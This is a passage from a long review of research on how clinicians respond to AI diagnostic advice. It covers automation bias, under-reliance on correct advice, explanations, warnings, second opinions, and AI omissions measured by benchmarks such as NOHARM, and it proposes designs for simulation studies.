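The researchers had planned for 50 physicians, enough to detect a difference of 8 points, so the 14-point difference they found is not marginal. But 22 physicians per group and six cases are a narrow basis for estimating the general size of the effect. The main score also does not show whether physicians adopted the planted error, because a physician who ignored the AI's wrong diagnosis but gave thin reasons would lose points too. It would help to know how often a physician's top diagnosis was the planted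 one.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) raised the more basic objection that wrong information from a colleague also misleads physicians. If it does so to the same extent, then Qazi and colleagues measured the effect of bad advice, and it may not have mattered that the advice came from an AI.

In the study by Staal and colleagues, most residents missed toxic megacolon after a wrong suggestion supposedly from another doctor. A review of AI in Alzheimer's diagnosis, *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, cites an earlier experiment in which physicians accepted correct suggested diagnoses more readily than they rejected incorrect ones.

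The trial could not settle the matter because it compared flawed AI advice only with sound AI advice. The difference between the two combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice. In the chest X-ray study by Lyell and colleagues, students scored 11 points lower with wrong advice than with no advice, and 32 points lower than with correct advice.

A test therefore needs one group that receives no advice and another that receives the same wrong advice attributed to a human. The scores below are invented.

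| What the group receives | Average score | Comparison with misleading AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice, labelled as AI | 50% | – |
| Correct advice, labelled as AI | 80% | 30 points: harm of the wrong advice plus lost benefit of the right advice |
| No advice | 65% | 15 points: harm of the wrong advice |
| The same misleading advice, labelled as a colleague's | 53% | 3 points: the part that depends on the AI label |

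With these numbers, wrong advice from the AI does real harm, but the same advice from a colleague would do nearly as much. A fifth group, given correct advice labelled as a colleague's, would show whether clinicians generally trust the AI more than a colleague or only fail to notice its errors.

Gaube and colleagues had already varied the stated source of the advice in a study of 265 physicians in the United States and Canada, 138 of them radiologists and the rest internists and emergency physicians. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays, six with correct advice and two with incorrect advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the physicians believed it came from an AI called CHEST-AI, and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. Both sources were described in almost the same words, as having a record on par with experts in the field.

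The label did not significantly affect accuracy in either group of physicians, but the quality of the advice did. Radiologists performed about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they did not follow it less.

This supports the objection, though not conclusively, because there can still be a moderate difference when a result is not significant. For the internists and emergency physicians, the estimates are compatible both with the label having no effect and with one label nearly doubling the odds of a correct answer. The study had no group without advice, so it cannot show how many of the errors the wrong advice caused. It also dates from before ChatGPT, and physicians may respond differently to a system that discusses a case in fluent prose. They may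 also respond differently to a real colleague, who can answer questions, than to Dr. Johnson, who was only a name on a screen.

A fair comparison of human and AI advice also has to keep everything but the label the same. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, tested AI agents rather than clinicians, but they met a problem that could also affect a study of clinicians. The strongest of their four models gave up a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when a false finding was attributed to a radiologist, and in only 1 of 13 when the same finding was attributed to a software tool. But the radiologist's finding arrived as a quoted sentence, while the tool's arrived as structured data and only if the model asked for it, so Roy and colleagues could not tell whether the label or the delivery made the difference. In a study of clinicians,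 the human and AI versions should appear on the same screen, at the same moment, in the same words.

The dispute is partly about what "automation bias" means. If it means accepting automated output without enough checking, physicians can show it even if they are just as credulous with colleagues. If it means trusting a machine *because* it is a machine, demonstrating it requires a comparison with advice labelled as human, which Qazi and colleagues did not have. A hospital deciding whether to install the AI can largely ignore this question and consider how much harm the AI's advice does compared with no advice. Even if an AI's mistakes are no more misleading than a colleague's, the AI may do more damage. Doctors ask colleagues about some patients, usually after looking at the case, while an AI can offer an opinion on every patient and repeat one mistake to every doctor in the hospital.

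### When the AI argues for its mistake

Explanations are supposed to help clinicians catch bad recommendations by exposing the bad reasoning behind them. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023, before their abstention study, using real cases of respiratory failure. As the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants saw an AI's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to see explanations too. Some ratings came from deliberately biased models, and the explanations did not reliably protect clinicians against them.

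Written explanations could be worse than heat maps in this respect, because a language model can argue persuasively for almost anything. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations on 111 medical students who had not yet started their main clinical rotations. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A third had no explanations, a third had correct ones, and a third had misleading ones that often drew a false conclusion from accurate premises.

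*Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (Solan, 2026) reports that students got 21% right without explanations, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. The option the AI had promoted made up 70% of the wrong answers in the misleading group, compared with 25% among students who saw no explanation.

These figures show why researchers should record which wrong answer a participant gives. Accuracy fell by only 12 points, partly because it was already low. But the share of all answers that went to the planted option more than tripled, from about 20% without explanations to about 64% with misleading ones (70% of the 91% that were wrong). The effect also depended on how persuasively the researchers wrote the error. On the most persuasive questions, 82% of students chose the planted answer, compared with 18% without explanations.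 On less persuasive ones, 42% did, compared with 23%.

Explanations also made students more confident. On a three-point scale, average confidence was 1.42 without explanations, 1.90 with correct ones and 1.92 with misleading ones. Students given correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those given misleading explanations were about equally confident either way. They could not have relied on their own doubt to judge when to ask for help.

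Teng and colleagues conclude that the harm of false explanations outweighs the benefit of correct ones for these students. The trial is better evidence that false explanations do harm than that correct ones help less. A score of 21% is close to what guessing would produce on questions with five options, so the material was probably too hard for the group. Correct explanations also raised scores by only two points, which is strange given how easily false ones led students to a wrong answer. Perhaps the false explanations argued for a particular option more directly than the correct ones did, which would mean the imbalance comes from how the explanations were written. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) adds that the students worked in an artificial test with no supervision, and that a senior clinician might have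 changed how they used the AI.

Practising doctors may be much harder to mislead. In August 2026, Xu and colleagues published an experiment on skin disease in *Nature Medicine* that had nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians. Laypeople who read a language model's explanations improved by about 13% when the AI was right and got worse by about 21% when it was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing argument for a wrong answer. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

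Xu's explanation is that an expert checks the AI's reasoning against what they already know, while a novice uses it to form an opinion. This fits the results, but the groups were also doing different tasks. Zewe notes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople decided whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians had the harder job of listing possible diagnoses. A clinician can add the AI's wrong suggestion to a list without removing the right one, but a layperson facing a yes-or-no question has to choose one answer. The physicians' resistance also weakened when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

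Clinicians in this experiment did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. Similarly, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong. A hospital whose tool provides explanations should therefore include them in its test, and ideally have some participants work without them.

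### Experience and individual differences

Experience offered less protection in a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious the image is. For each mammogram they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all right, so that readers would come to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

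*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Accuracy was therefore about 60 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions among the least experienced readers and about 37 points lower among the most experienced, who still rated more than half of the misleading cases incorrectly.

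These effects are among the largest in the studies described here, which the design helps to explain. Readers had just seen the system get 10 cases in a row right. The study also compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so, as in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the differences include the lost benefit of good advice. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories can also be hard to tell apart, so unsure readers may see little reason to overrule a suggestion one category away from their own. The 10 trust-building cases are still useful, because a clinician who has used an accurate AI for months has also had a long run of good advice before the first serious error.

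Some researchers hope that simulations can identify which clinicians are most at risk. Gaube and colleagues called physicians "susceptible" if they followed every piece of wrong advice, as 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians did. Another 28% of radiologists and 17% of the other physicians rejected all of it. These figures imply that radiologists followed about 50% of the wrong advice and the other physicians about 62%.

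But each physician saw only two pieces of wrong advice. If every radiologist had the same independent 50% chance of following each piece, 25% would have followed both and 25% neither. The real figures are barely higher, so most of the variation could be luck. None of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of practice and attitudes to AI, significantly predicted who was susceptible. Two errors per person are enough to estimate how a group behaves, but too few for a hospital to decide which of its doctors may work with the AI.

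### Whether outcomes reveal the error

A single case can't show whether clinicians would notice over time that the advice was wrong, as patients who should have recovered did not. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with an invented disease and drug. In the first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 patients. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

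The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. Yet physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated how well the drug worked on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

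When physicians followed the labels, the results made the labels look true. Because physicians treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the other group. To detect that the labels were false, a physician would have had to compare recovery between the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients. But the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to judge what happens without the drug.

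In the second experiment, 118 other physicians did not have this excuse. The drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so both groups recovered at the same rate however many patients a physician treated. Physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They believed that the drug worked and that it worked better in the "highly sensitive" group, rating its effectiveness at 67.6 for that group and 47.2 for the others, when the correct rating for both was zero.

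In the first experiment, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this AI was had a significant effect on which patients they treated. The radiologists who disliked CHEST-AI's advice also followed it anyway. Together, these findings suggest that a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for watching what people do.

Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have been behaving sensibly. The physicians could learn about the disease only from the AI and the outcomes, nobody had told them that the AI was experimental, and doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of the treatment decisions, but a weaker one of the final ratings, because by then each physician had seen 60 outcomes. The objection from Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu applies here too. In 2025 Vinas and colleagues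 had found the same pattern in members of the public, without presenting the labels as an AI's. The new experiments had no group with labels from a human expert and no group without labels, so they show that physicians trusted a wrong classification, but not that they trusted it because it came from an AI.

### Warnings and accuracy cues

The simplest remedy is to tell users that the AI makes mistakes. In a randomised trial with medical students, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, found that such warnings did not meaningfully change the students' diagnoses, possibly because the students were already sceptical. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* reports that their weight of advice, a measure of how far people move their answers towards the advice, was well below the average in other research.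 A general warning also doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, so users can act on it only by trusting all the advice a little less, including the good advice.

More specific cues did better in a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 physicians, all of whom had training in AI, worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

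Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be large or barely worthwhile. Everyone in the cue group saw both the benchmark figure and the case ratings, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The case ratings are the more likely cause, because general warnings failed.

These cues may also help less in practice. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations by hand, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. In real use, language models trained on similar text may make the same error, and the light would then be green beside a wrong answer. A clinician who had learned to rely on the light might be less likely to catch that error than one who had never used the light. Before a hospital adopts such a cue, it should test some cases in which the AI and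 the cue are both wrong.

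## Correct advice that conflicts with the clinician's first impression

A test with only wrong advice cannot distinguish clinicians who spot an AI's mistakes from those who reject almost anything that contradicts them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed 10 datasets with more than 41,000 decisions and found that people had a strong tendency to reject advice that contradicted them. Four of the datasets were medical, covering skin cancer and colonoscopy, and the others covered tasks such as spotting deepfakes. People kept a correct initial answer 80% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it, but switched from a wrong initial answer to the AI's correct one only 34% of the time.

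Testing these people with wrong advice alone would make them look careful and miss their more common error, which was rejecting correct advice. Correct advice contradicted their first impression in 21% of all cases, and wrong advice did so in 13%. Out of every 100 cases, they rejected correct advice and stayed wrong in about 14, and accepted wrong advice and became wrong in about three.

### Producing the conflict

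Correct advice that conflicts with a clinician's first impression is harder to prepare than wrong advice, because the conflict depends on each clinician's initial answer. In the pilot of the invented case of a 74-year-old woman, correct advice would have contradicted only eight of the 20 clinicians.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a conflict. This is easy when both answers are yes or no, but *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, notes that it is subtler when the advice is a probability. If a clinician estimates a 60% chance of pneumonia and the AI estimates 45%, both estimates may justify antibiotics. A sensible rule is to count a conflict only when following the advice would change the treatment.

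One way to get enough conflicts is to choose cases that many clinicians initially get wrong. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) analysed responses from 228 physicians, whose unaided treatment choices were optimal only 47.1% of the time. Correct advice on those cases would contradict about half of the physicians. Most case sets produce far fewer conflicts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) collected 736 decisions from 46 physicians working in dermatology, and only 171 of the decisions (23%) involved correct advice after a wrong initial answer.

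The problem with this method is that clinicians see correct contradicting advice only when they have made a mistake. Those who know least about the cases see the most of it, and a very good clinician may see none. If a study finds that people accept 60% of correct contradictions and reject 70% of wrong ones, the two figures describe different people on different cases. A fairer comparison randomly gives half of the clinicians who got a case wrong the correct advice and the other half only a prompt to reconsider. Both halves made the same mistake, so the difference between them is the effect of the advice.

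Building a test from hard, unfamiliar cases may also make clinicians look more open to correction than they usually are. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), physicians left their initial plans unchanged in 22.1% of familiar primary care cases but in only 7.5% of specialist cases.

The alternative is to choose the advice after the clinician has answered. Software reads the initial answer and picks advice that contradicts it, so every clinician experiences conflict. But advice that contradicts a correct answer must be wrong. Software that always contradicts would therefore give weak clinicians mostly accurate advice and strong clinicians mostly inaccurate advice, and the strong clinicians would have good reason to stop listening. If the software contradicts only wrong answers, its advice is always correct, but again only the clinicians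 who made mistakes experience conflict.

Either method may also make clinicians more stubborn, because people who have just committed to an answer may want to defend it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the study of 227 radiologists that Rajpurkar described. Some radiologists assessed the same patients with and without AI, at least two weeks apart, while others always answered before seeing the AI's prediction. The researchers found no evidence that order affected diagnostic quality. With separate sessions, however, a radiologist might give a different answer two weeks later even without advice, and researchers could mistake this for a response to the AI.

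### Advice chosen at random after the initial answer

In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (2025), Ryan, Yang and colleagues used a version of the second method that does not manipulate the AI's accuracy. They had 420 US primary care physicians read about a patient with symptoms of depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The physicians judged whether the patient was a good candidate for an antidepressant or an ADHD referral, saw a randomly chosen AI recommendation, and decided again. Because the choice was random, the recommendation contradicted about half of the physicians, whatever their first judgment.

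The group sizes in the table below are worked out from the paper's percentages and odds ratios.

| Initial view | AI's recommendation | Physicians | Changed their decision | Said they would have decided differently without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against treatment or referral | For | 30 | 67% | 27% |
| Against treatment or referral | Against | 33 | 18% | 6% |
| For treatment or referral | Against | 181 | 22% | 27% |
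| For treatment or referral | For | 176 | 5% | 7% |

A comparison group is necessary because some physicians change their minds even when the AI agrees with them. In the rows where the AI agreed, 18% of physicians who were initially against treatment did so. The AI's contradiction therefore accounts for about 49 of the 67 percentage points. The 67% is also imprecise because it comes from only 30 physicians, 20 of whom changed their minds. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%.

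Physicians who disagreed with the AI switched to its recommendation far more often when it advised treatment than when it advised against it. Ryan and colleagues suggest that declining a treatment the AI has recommended may feel riskier, for the patient and for the physician's own liability. A simpler explanation is that physicians who initially opposed treatment may have been less sure of their view, since about 85% initially favoured treatment and the cases probably leaned that way. In either case, a test should include correct advice to add a treatment and correct advice to withhold one, because clinicians who accept the first may resist the second.

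The last column suggests that clinicians can't reliably report how much the AI influenced them. Of the physicians who were initially against treatment and received AI advice to treat, two thirds changed their decision, but only about a quarter said they would have decided differently without the AI.

The researchers did not define a correct answer, so the study shows how readily physicians defer to an AI but not whether they were right to do so. Measuring under-reliance requires a case with a reference answer.

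### How often clinicians accept the correction

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) provides the broadest medical evidence, combining six simulation studies with more than 300 professionals. The tasks were reading knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays and heart tracings, and three kinds of endoscopy. Participants recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice, and then gave a final diagnosis. The AI was usually set to be right about 80% of the time. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points according to the abstract, but by 3.5 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.1) in the paper's pooled analysis.

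In the study by Cabitza and colleagues, participants kept their own answer 72% of the time when the AI contradicted them. Keeping an answer is under-reliance only when the AI is right, so the researchers separated those cases from the ones where the AI was wrong. Participants who were right when the AI was wrong usually kept their answer. When participants were wrong and the AI was right, the odds that they would stay wrong were about twice the odds that they would correct themselves. The researchers conclude that under-reliance was more common and more damaging than over-reliance.

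The results varied widely between tasks. Radiologists kept their own answer in 87% of conflicts over knee scans, while orthopaedic specialists did so in 56% of conflicts over spinal X-rays. Spinal X-rays were the only task on which under-reliance did not appear, but only seven specialists read them, with 12 images each, so this exception may not mean much. The endoscopy studies supplied 274 of the participants, so the sample was less varied than "six diagnostic settings" suggests.

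Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about head CT scans in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. They asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees from 10 countries to look for bleeding in the skull. Each participant read the same 50 cases in three sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction and once with the prediction plus marks on the scan. Rejecting correct advice hurt performance more than accepting wrong advice did, and the marks reduced the problem, particularly on difficult scans that did show bleeding. The study is public as an abstract, which gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

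Participants in the head CT study under-relied on the AI when they were very uncertain, even though that is when advice should be most welcome. Perhaps people who are baffled by a scan also can't see what the AI has found, so they can't confirm it. That would also explain why marks on the scan helped.

Experience may make this problem worse. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that Jussupow and colleagues had earlier found that experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their initial diagnosis, while novices were more likely to follow wrong advice. In Dratsch's mammography study, very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better than less experienced readers did. If the confidence behind that resistance also makes senior doctors reject correct advice, a test with only wrong advice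 would overrate them.

Clinicians sometimes accept correction more readily, though. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a language model's answers (Llama-4 Scout) and the medical sources it cited. When the model correctly contradicted them, they adopted its answer 64% of the time, nearly twice the rate that Berger and colleagues found. They also kept 65% of their correct answers when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

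The citations seem to have mattered. Each physician judged whether the sources supported the model's answer, and the table shows the results for the two kinds of conflict.

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician initially wrong: adopted the correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician initially right: kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

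Physicians accepted both good and bad advice more often when they found its sources convincing. These judgments were not randomly assigned, so some physicians may have found a source convincing because they were already inclined to agree. The wrong-advice figures also come from only 48 decisions. Even so, a developer who adds citations to get clinicians to accept more correct advice should also test the new version with wrong advice.

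### How far the clinician should move

Correct advice does not always justify changing a decision. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure that a patient has a urinary tract infection, and then a test that is right more than half the time comes back negative. The doctor should become less sure, but may still be right to treat.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Each test result multiplies the odds by a fixed number called a likelihood ratio. The AI tool in Huang and colleagues' study of Danish family doctors had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, so a positive result doubles the odds (0.8 / 0.4) and a negative one divides them by three (0.2 / 0.6). After a negative result, the doctor's odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, or 75%. If the doctor would treat anyone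 above 50%, they should lower the estimate but keep the prescription.

A yes-or-no score would count a doctor who took the AI's advice seriously but kept the same decision as having ignored it. Researchers can see whether a clinician took the advice seriously by asking for a probability before and after it.

Huang and colleagues used this approach to compare the AI with an equally accurate urine dipstick. They randomly assigned each doctor to see results from one or the other. The dipstick results moved the doctors' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The AI results moved them 7.6 points (41%) less.

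The next table applies the study's average estimates to a doctor who starts at 50%.

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Average doctor with the dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| Average doctor with the AI | 65% | 35% |

The doctors were close to the ideal when they used the dipstick, so they seem to have understood test accuracy. But they shifted their estimates by about 15 points in either direction when they used the AI, as if a negative result were no more informative than a positive one. Danish doctors learn in training that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection, but they seem not to have applied this reasoning to a new tool with the same accuracy.

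Doctors who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to drop that plan after a negative result from the AI than after a negative dipstick result.

The 41% average combines two quite different groups. About a third of the doctors who saw the AI barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick. The rest responded to a positive AI result as strongly as to a positive dipstick. A hospital with such a split would probably do better to find out what the sceptics object to than to urge everyone to trust the AI a little more. In the study, doctors who ignored the tool tended to mention general distrust or not knowing how it worked, while those who used it mentioned its accuracy or the extra data it drew on. Nobody mentioned liability, but malpractice suits are very rare in Denmark, so this is weak evidence against Ryan and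 colleagues' explanation for American physicians.

The sceptics' caution is also defensible. They had used dipsticks for years, whereas the AI was hypothetical and they had only the researchers' word for its accuracy. They might become less cautious after a few months with a tool that worked.

In a later part of the study, doctors saw both results together. Half learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added little or no new information. These doctors should have changed their estimates by about 7 points less than the others, but they changed them by almost the same amount. An AI that agrees with a clinician can therefore give the clinician false confidence when both rely on the same evidence.

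### When the clinician knows something the AI does not

Keeping to a first impression is sensible when the clinician has information that the AI lacks. Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists a chest X-ray alone, or with AI predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the reason for the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. On average, the history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was highly confident or the radiologist was unsure, and worsened them when the AI was uncertain or the radiologist was confident.

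A confident radiologist who discounts an uncertain prediction is therefore often right. But the radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall and, like the Danish doctors, treated its prediction as separate evidence from their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. Counting the same evidence twice can make a diagnosis worse than it would have been without any advice, while underweighting alone would only have reduced the benefit of the AI.

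Participants in a simulation need to know what information the AI received. Otherwise they have to guess whether its advice already accounts for the finding that makes them disagree. Researchers can also test how well clinicians use information the AI lacks. Suppose a doctor diagnoses a fictional patient with only heart failure, and the AI correctly adds pneumonia and recommends amoxicillin. In one version of the case, she mentions that amoxicillin once made her throat swell, which is not in her records. The doctor should then accept the pneumonia diagnosis but choose another antibiotic. A doctor who also refuses amoxicillin in the version where she mentions no reaction is probably resisting the AI.

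A clinician and an AI can agree on the facts and still disagree about treatment. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) describe an invented 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding from the gut. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and afraid of bleeding again. The AI and the doctor agree about the scan, and both options are cautious, since one guards against the clot and the other against bleeding. The doctor could also settle on a short course of treatment, which neither had proposed at first.

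Pozzi and colleagues use this case to argue against any fixed rule for disagreements, such as deferring to the more accurate party or always letting the human overrule the machine. They are right that accuracy can't determine how much risk of bleeding a patient should accept. Their argument is weaker for a question such as whether a scan shows bleeding in the skull, where one answer is correct and the clinician may have no more information than the AI. Researchers should use questions of that kind to test correct advice that conflicts with the clinician's first impression, and score choices that depend on the patient's values against a range of acceptable plans.

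Cost is another legitimate reason to reject advice. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* points out that a language model can list every textbook test and referral without bearing the cost, whereas doctors have to ration tests and often spread them over several visits. A doctor who leaves out a recommended scan may agree it would be useful but think it can wait.

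### Asking a second clinician

In 2022 the philosophers Kempt and Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement". Under this rule, if an AI's diagnosis contradicts that of the physician in charge, the physician must ask another physician for a second opinion. As Pozzi and colleagues describe the reasoning, two physicians can explain their reasons to each other and share responsibility for the decision, but an AI can do neither in the same way.

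Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion takes time, which a patient with a blood clot in the lung may not have, and that the second doctor may add a third view instead of settling the matter. The rule also does nothing when the physician and the AI agree on the same mistake, which is a serious problem because agreement makes a clinician less likely to look again.

Berger and colleagues provide some evidence of how well such a rule might work. They simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides when they disagree. In all 10 datasets, this procedure did better than the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. The average gain was 4.5 percentage points.

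The second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, did better mainly by siding with the AI when it was right. They did so in 71% of such conflicts, while advised people changed their own answers in 34%. But the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for advised people, probably because the cases the AI got wrong were also hard for humans. The procedure did better overall because the AI's contradictions were more often right than wrong. With a less accurate AI, it could do worse than leaving the decision to one advised clinician, so a second opinion is a better remedy for under-reliance than for over-reliance.

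These figures may not hold in a hospital. The researchers combined answers people had already given separately, so the second person didn't know about the disagreement. A senior doctor called to the bedside usually hears the colleague's opinion first, and perhaps the AI's advice too. Kempt and Nagel's rule depends on the two doctors discussing their reasons, which could improve the decision or pass on the first doctor's mistake. The procedure also takes a lot of staff time, since 22% to 49% of cases in the datasets needed a second person.

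A simulation could compare the two versions. When the AI contradicts a participant, the researchers would send the case to a second clinician, who would be randomly assigned to see either the case alone or the case with both opinions. If second clinicians do better without the opinions, a hospital that adopts the rule should withhold the opinions until the second clinician has answered.

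## Incomplete advice and AI that withholds an answer

When the AI's advice is incomplete, the clinician may see nothing to disagree with. If a patient has both pneumonia and heart failure and the AI names only pneumonia, a clinician who also thought only of pneumonia will take the advice as confirmation.

AI advice can leave out a diagnosis, an action or a warning without indicating that anything is missing, or the AI can openly withhold an answer. The table gives an example of each of these four forms for the invented 74-year-old woman, who needs oxygen, antibiotics and an intravenous diuretic. Suppose she also takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Doctors should pause it while a patient takes the antibiotic clarithromycin, because the combination can damage muscle.

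| Form | AI's message | What the clinician has to supply | Sign that they looked for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing diagnosis | "Pneumonia likely. Give oxygen and antibiotics." | Heart failure and the diuretic | Opens the NT-proBNP result |
| Missing action | "Pneumonia and heart failure likely. Give oxygen and antibiotics." | The diuretic | Checks which diuretic she normally takes |
| Missing warning | "Pneumonia and heart failure likely. Give oxygen, an intravenous diuretic and antibiotics including clarithromycin." | A pause in the simvastatin | Opens her medication list or an interaction checker |
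| Open abstention | "Pneumonia likely. The model defers to you on heart failure." | A judgment on heart failure, and the diuretic | Opens the NT-proBNP result |

A careful reader can notice the missing action from the message alone, because it names heart failure but offers no treatment. Noticing the missing diagnosis or the missing warning requires the chart. Only the abstention shows the clinician which part of the advice is missing. Researchers should therefore report results for each form separately.

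### Scoring what the clinician supplies

Unflagged omissions are hard to notice because the clinician has to think of the missing item unprompted, and has little reason to look for one when the rest of the advice is correct. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) point out in *First, do NOHARM* that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks the same as a complete one.

Researchers need to record whether the clinician supplied the missing item and whether they looked for it. A clinician who never opened the NT-proBNP result and gave no diuretic probably treated the AI's message as complete. One who opened the result and still gave no diuretic may have misread it or not known what it meant. Lyell and colleagues describe a similar "looking but not seeing" effect in research outside medicine, in which some people followed wrong automated advice even after viewing all the information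 they needed to reject it. A reminder to check the chart might help the first clinician but probably not the second.

The clinician's initial answer also helps show whether the advice caused an omission. A clinician who planned a diuretic and dropped it after reading the advice has made a harmful switch, while one who never considered a diuretic might have missed it anyway. In the invented pilot, two of 20 clinicians missed the heart failure without advice. If eight of 20 similar clinicians miss it after reading the incomplete message, the message accounts for about six of those misses.

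### How often medical AI leaves something out

Omission seems to be the most common serious fault in AI medical advice. NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, has 100 cases based on questions that doctors at Stanford Health Care sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants with altered details. The first version, in 2025, tested 31 language models, and omissions made up 76.6% of their errors. The 2026 revision focuses on 20 newer models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions.

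These figures depend on what counts as an error. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9, according to whether the benefits outweighed the harms. An AI makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. An error is severe only if all three physicians considered the potential harm severe. An AI that gives three sound suggestions can therefore still make several errors of omission. Doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of cases.

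This definition may overstate how much the systems leave out. Wu and colleagues used software to compare each answer with the list, and the software often counted an action as missing when the AI had implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Omissions also made up a larger share of severe errors among weaker models, so the overall figure may be too high for the best ones. But a clinician who treats the answer as a full plan could still miss something important, and a simulation can measure how often that happens.

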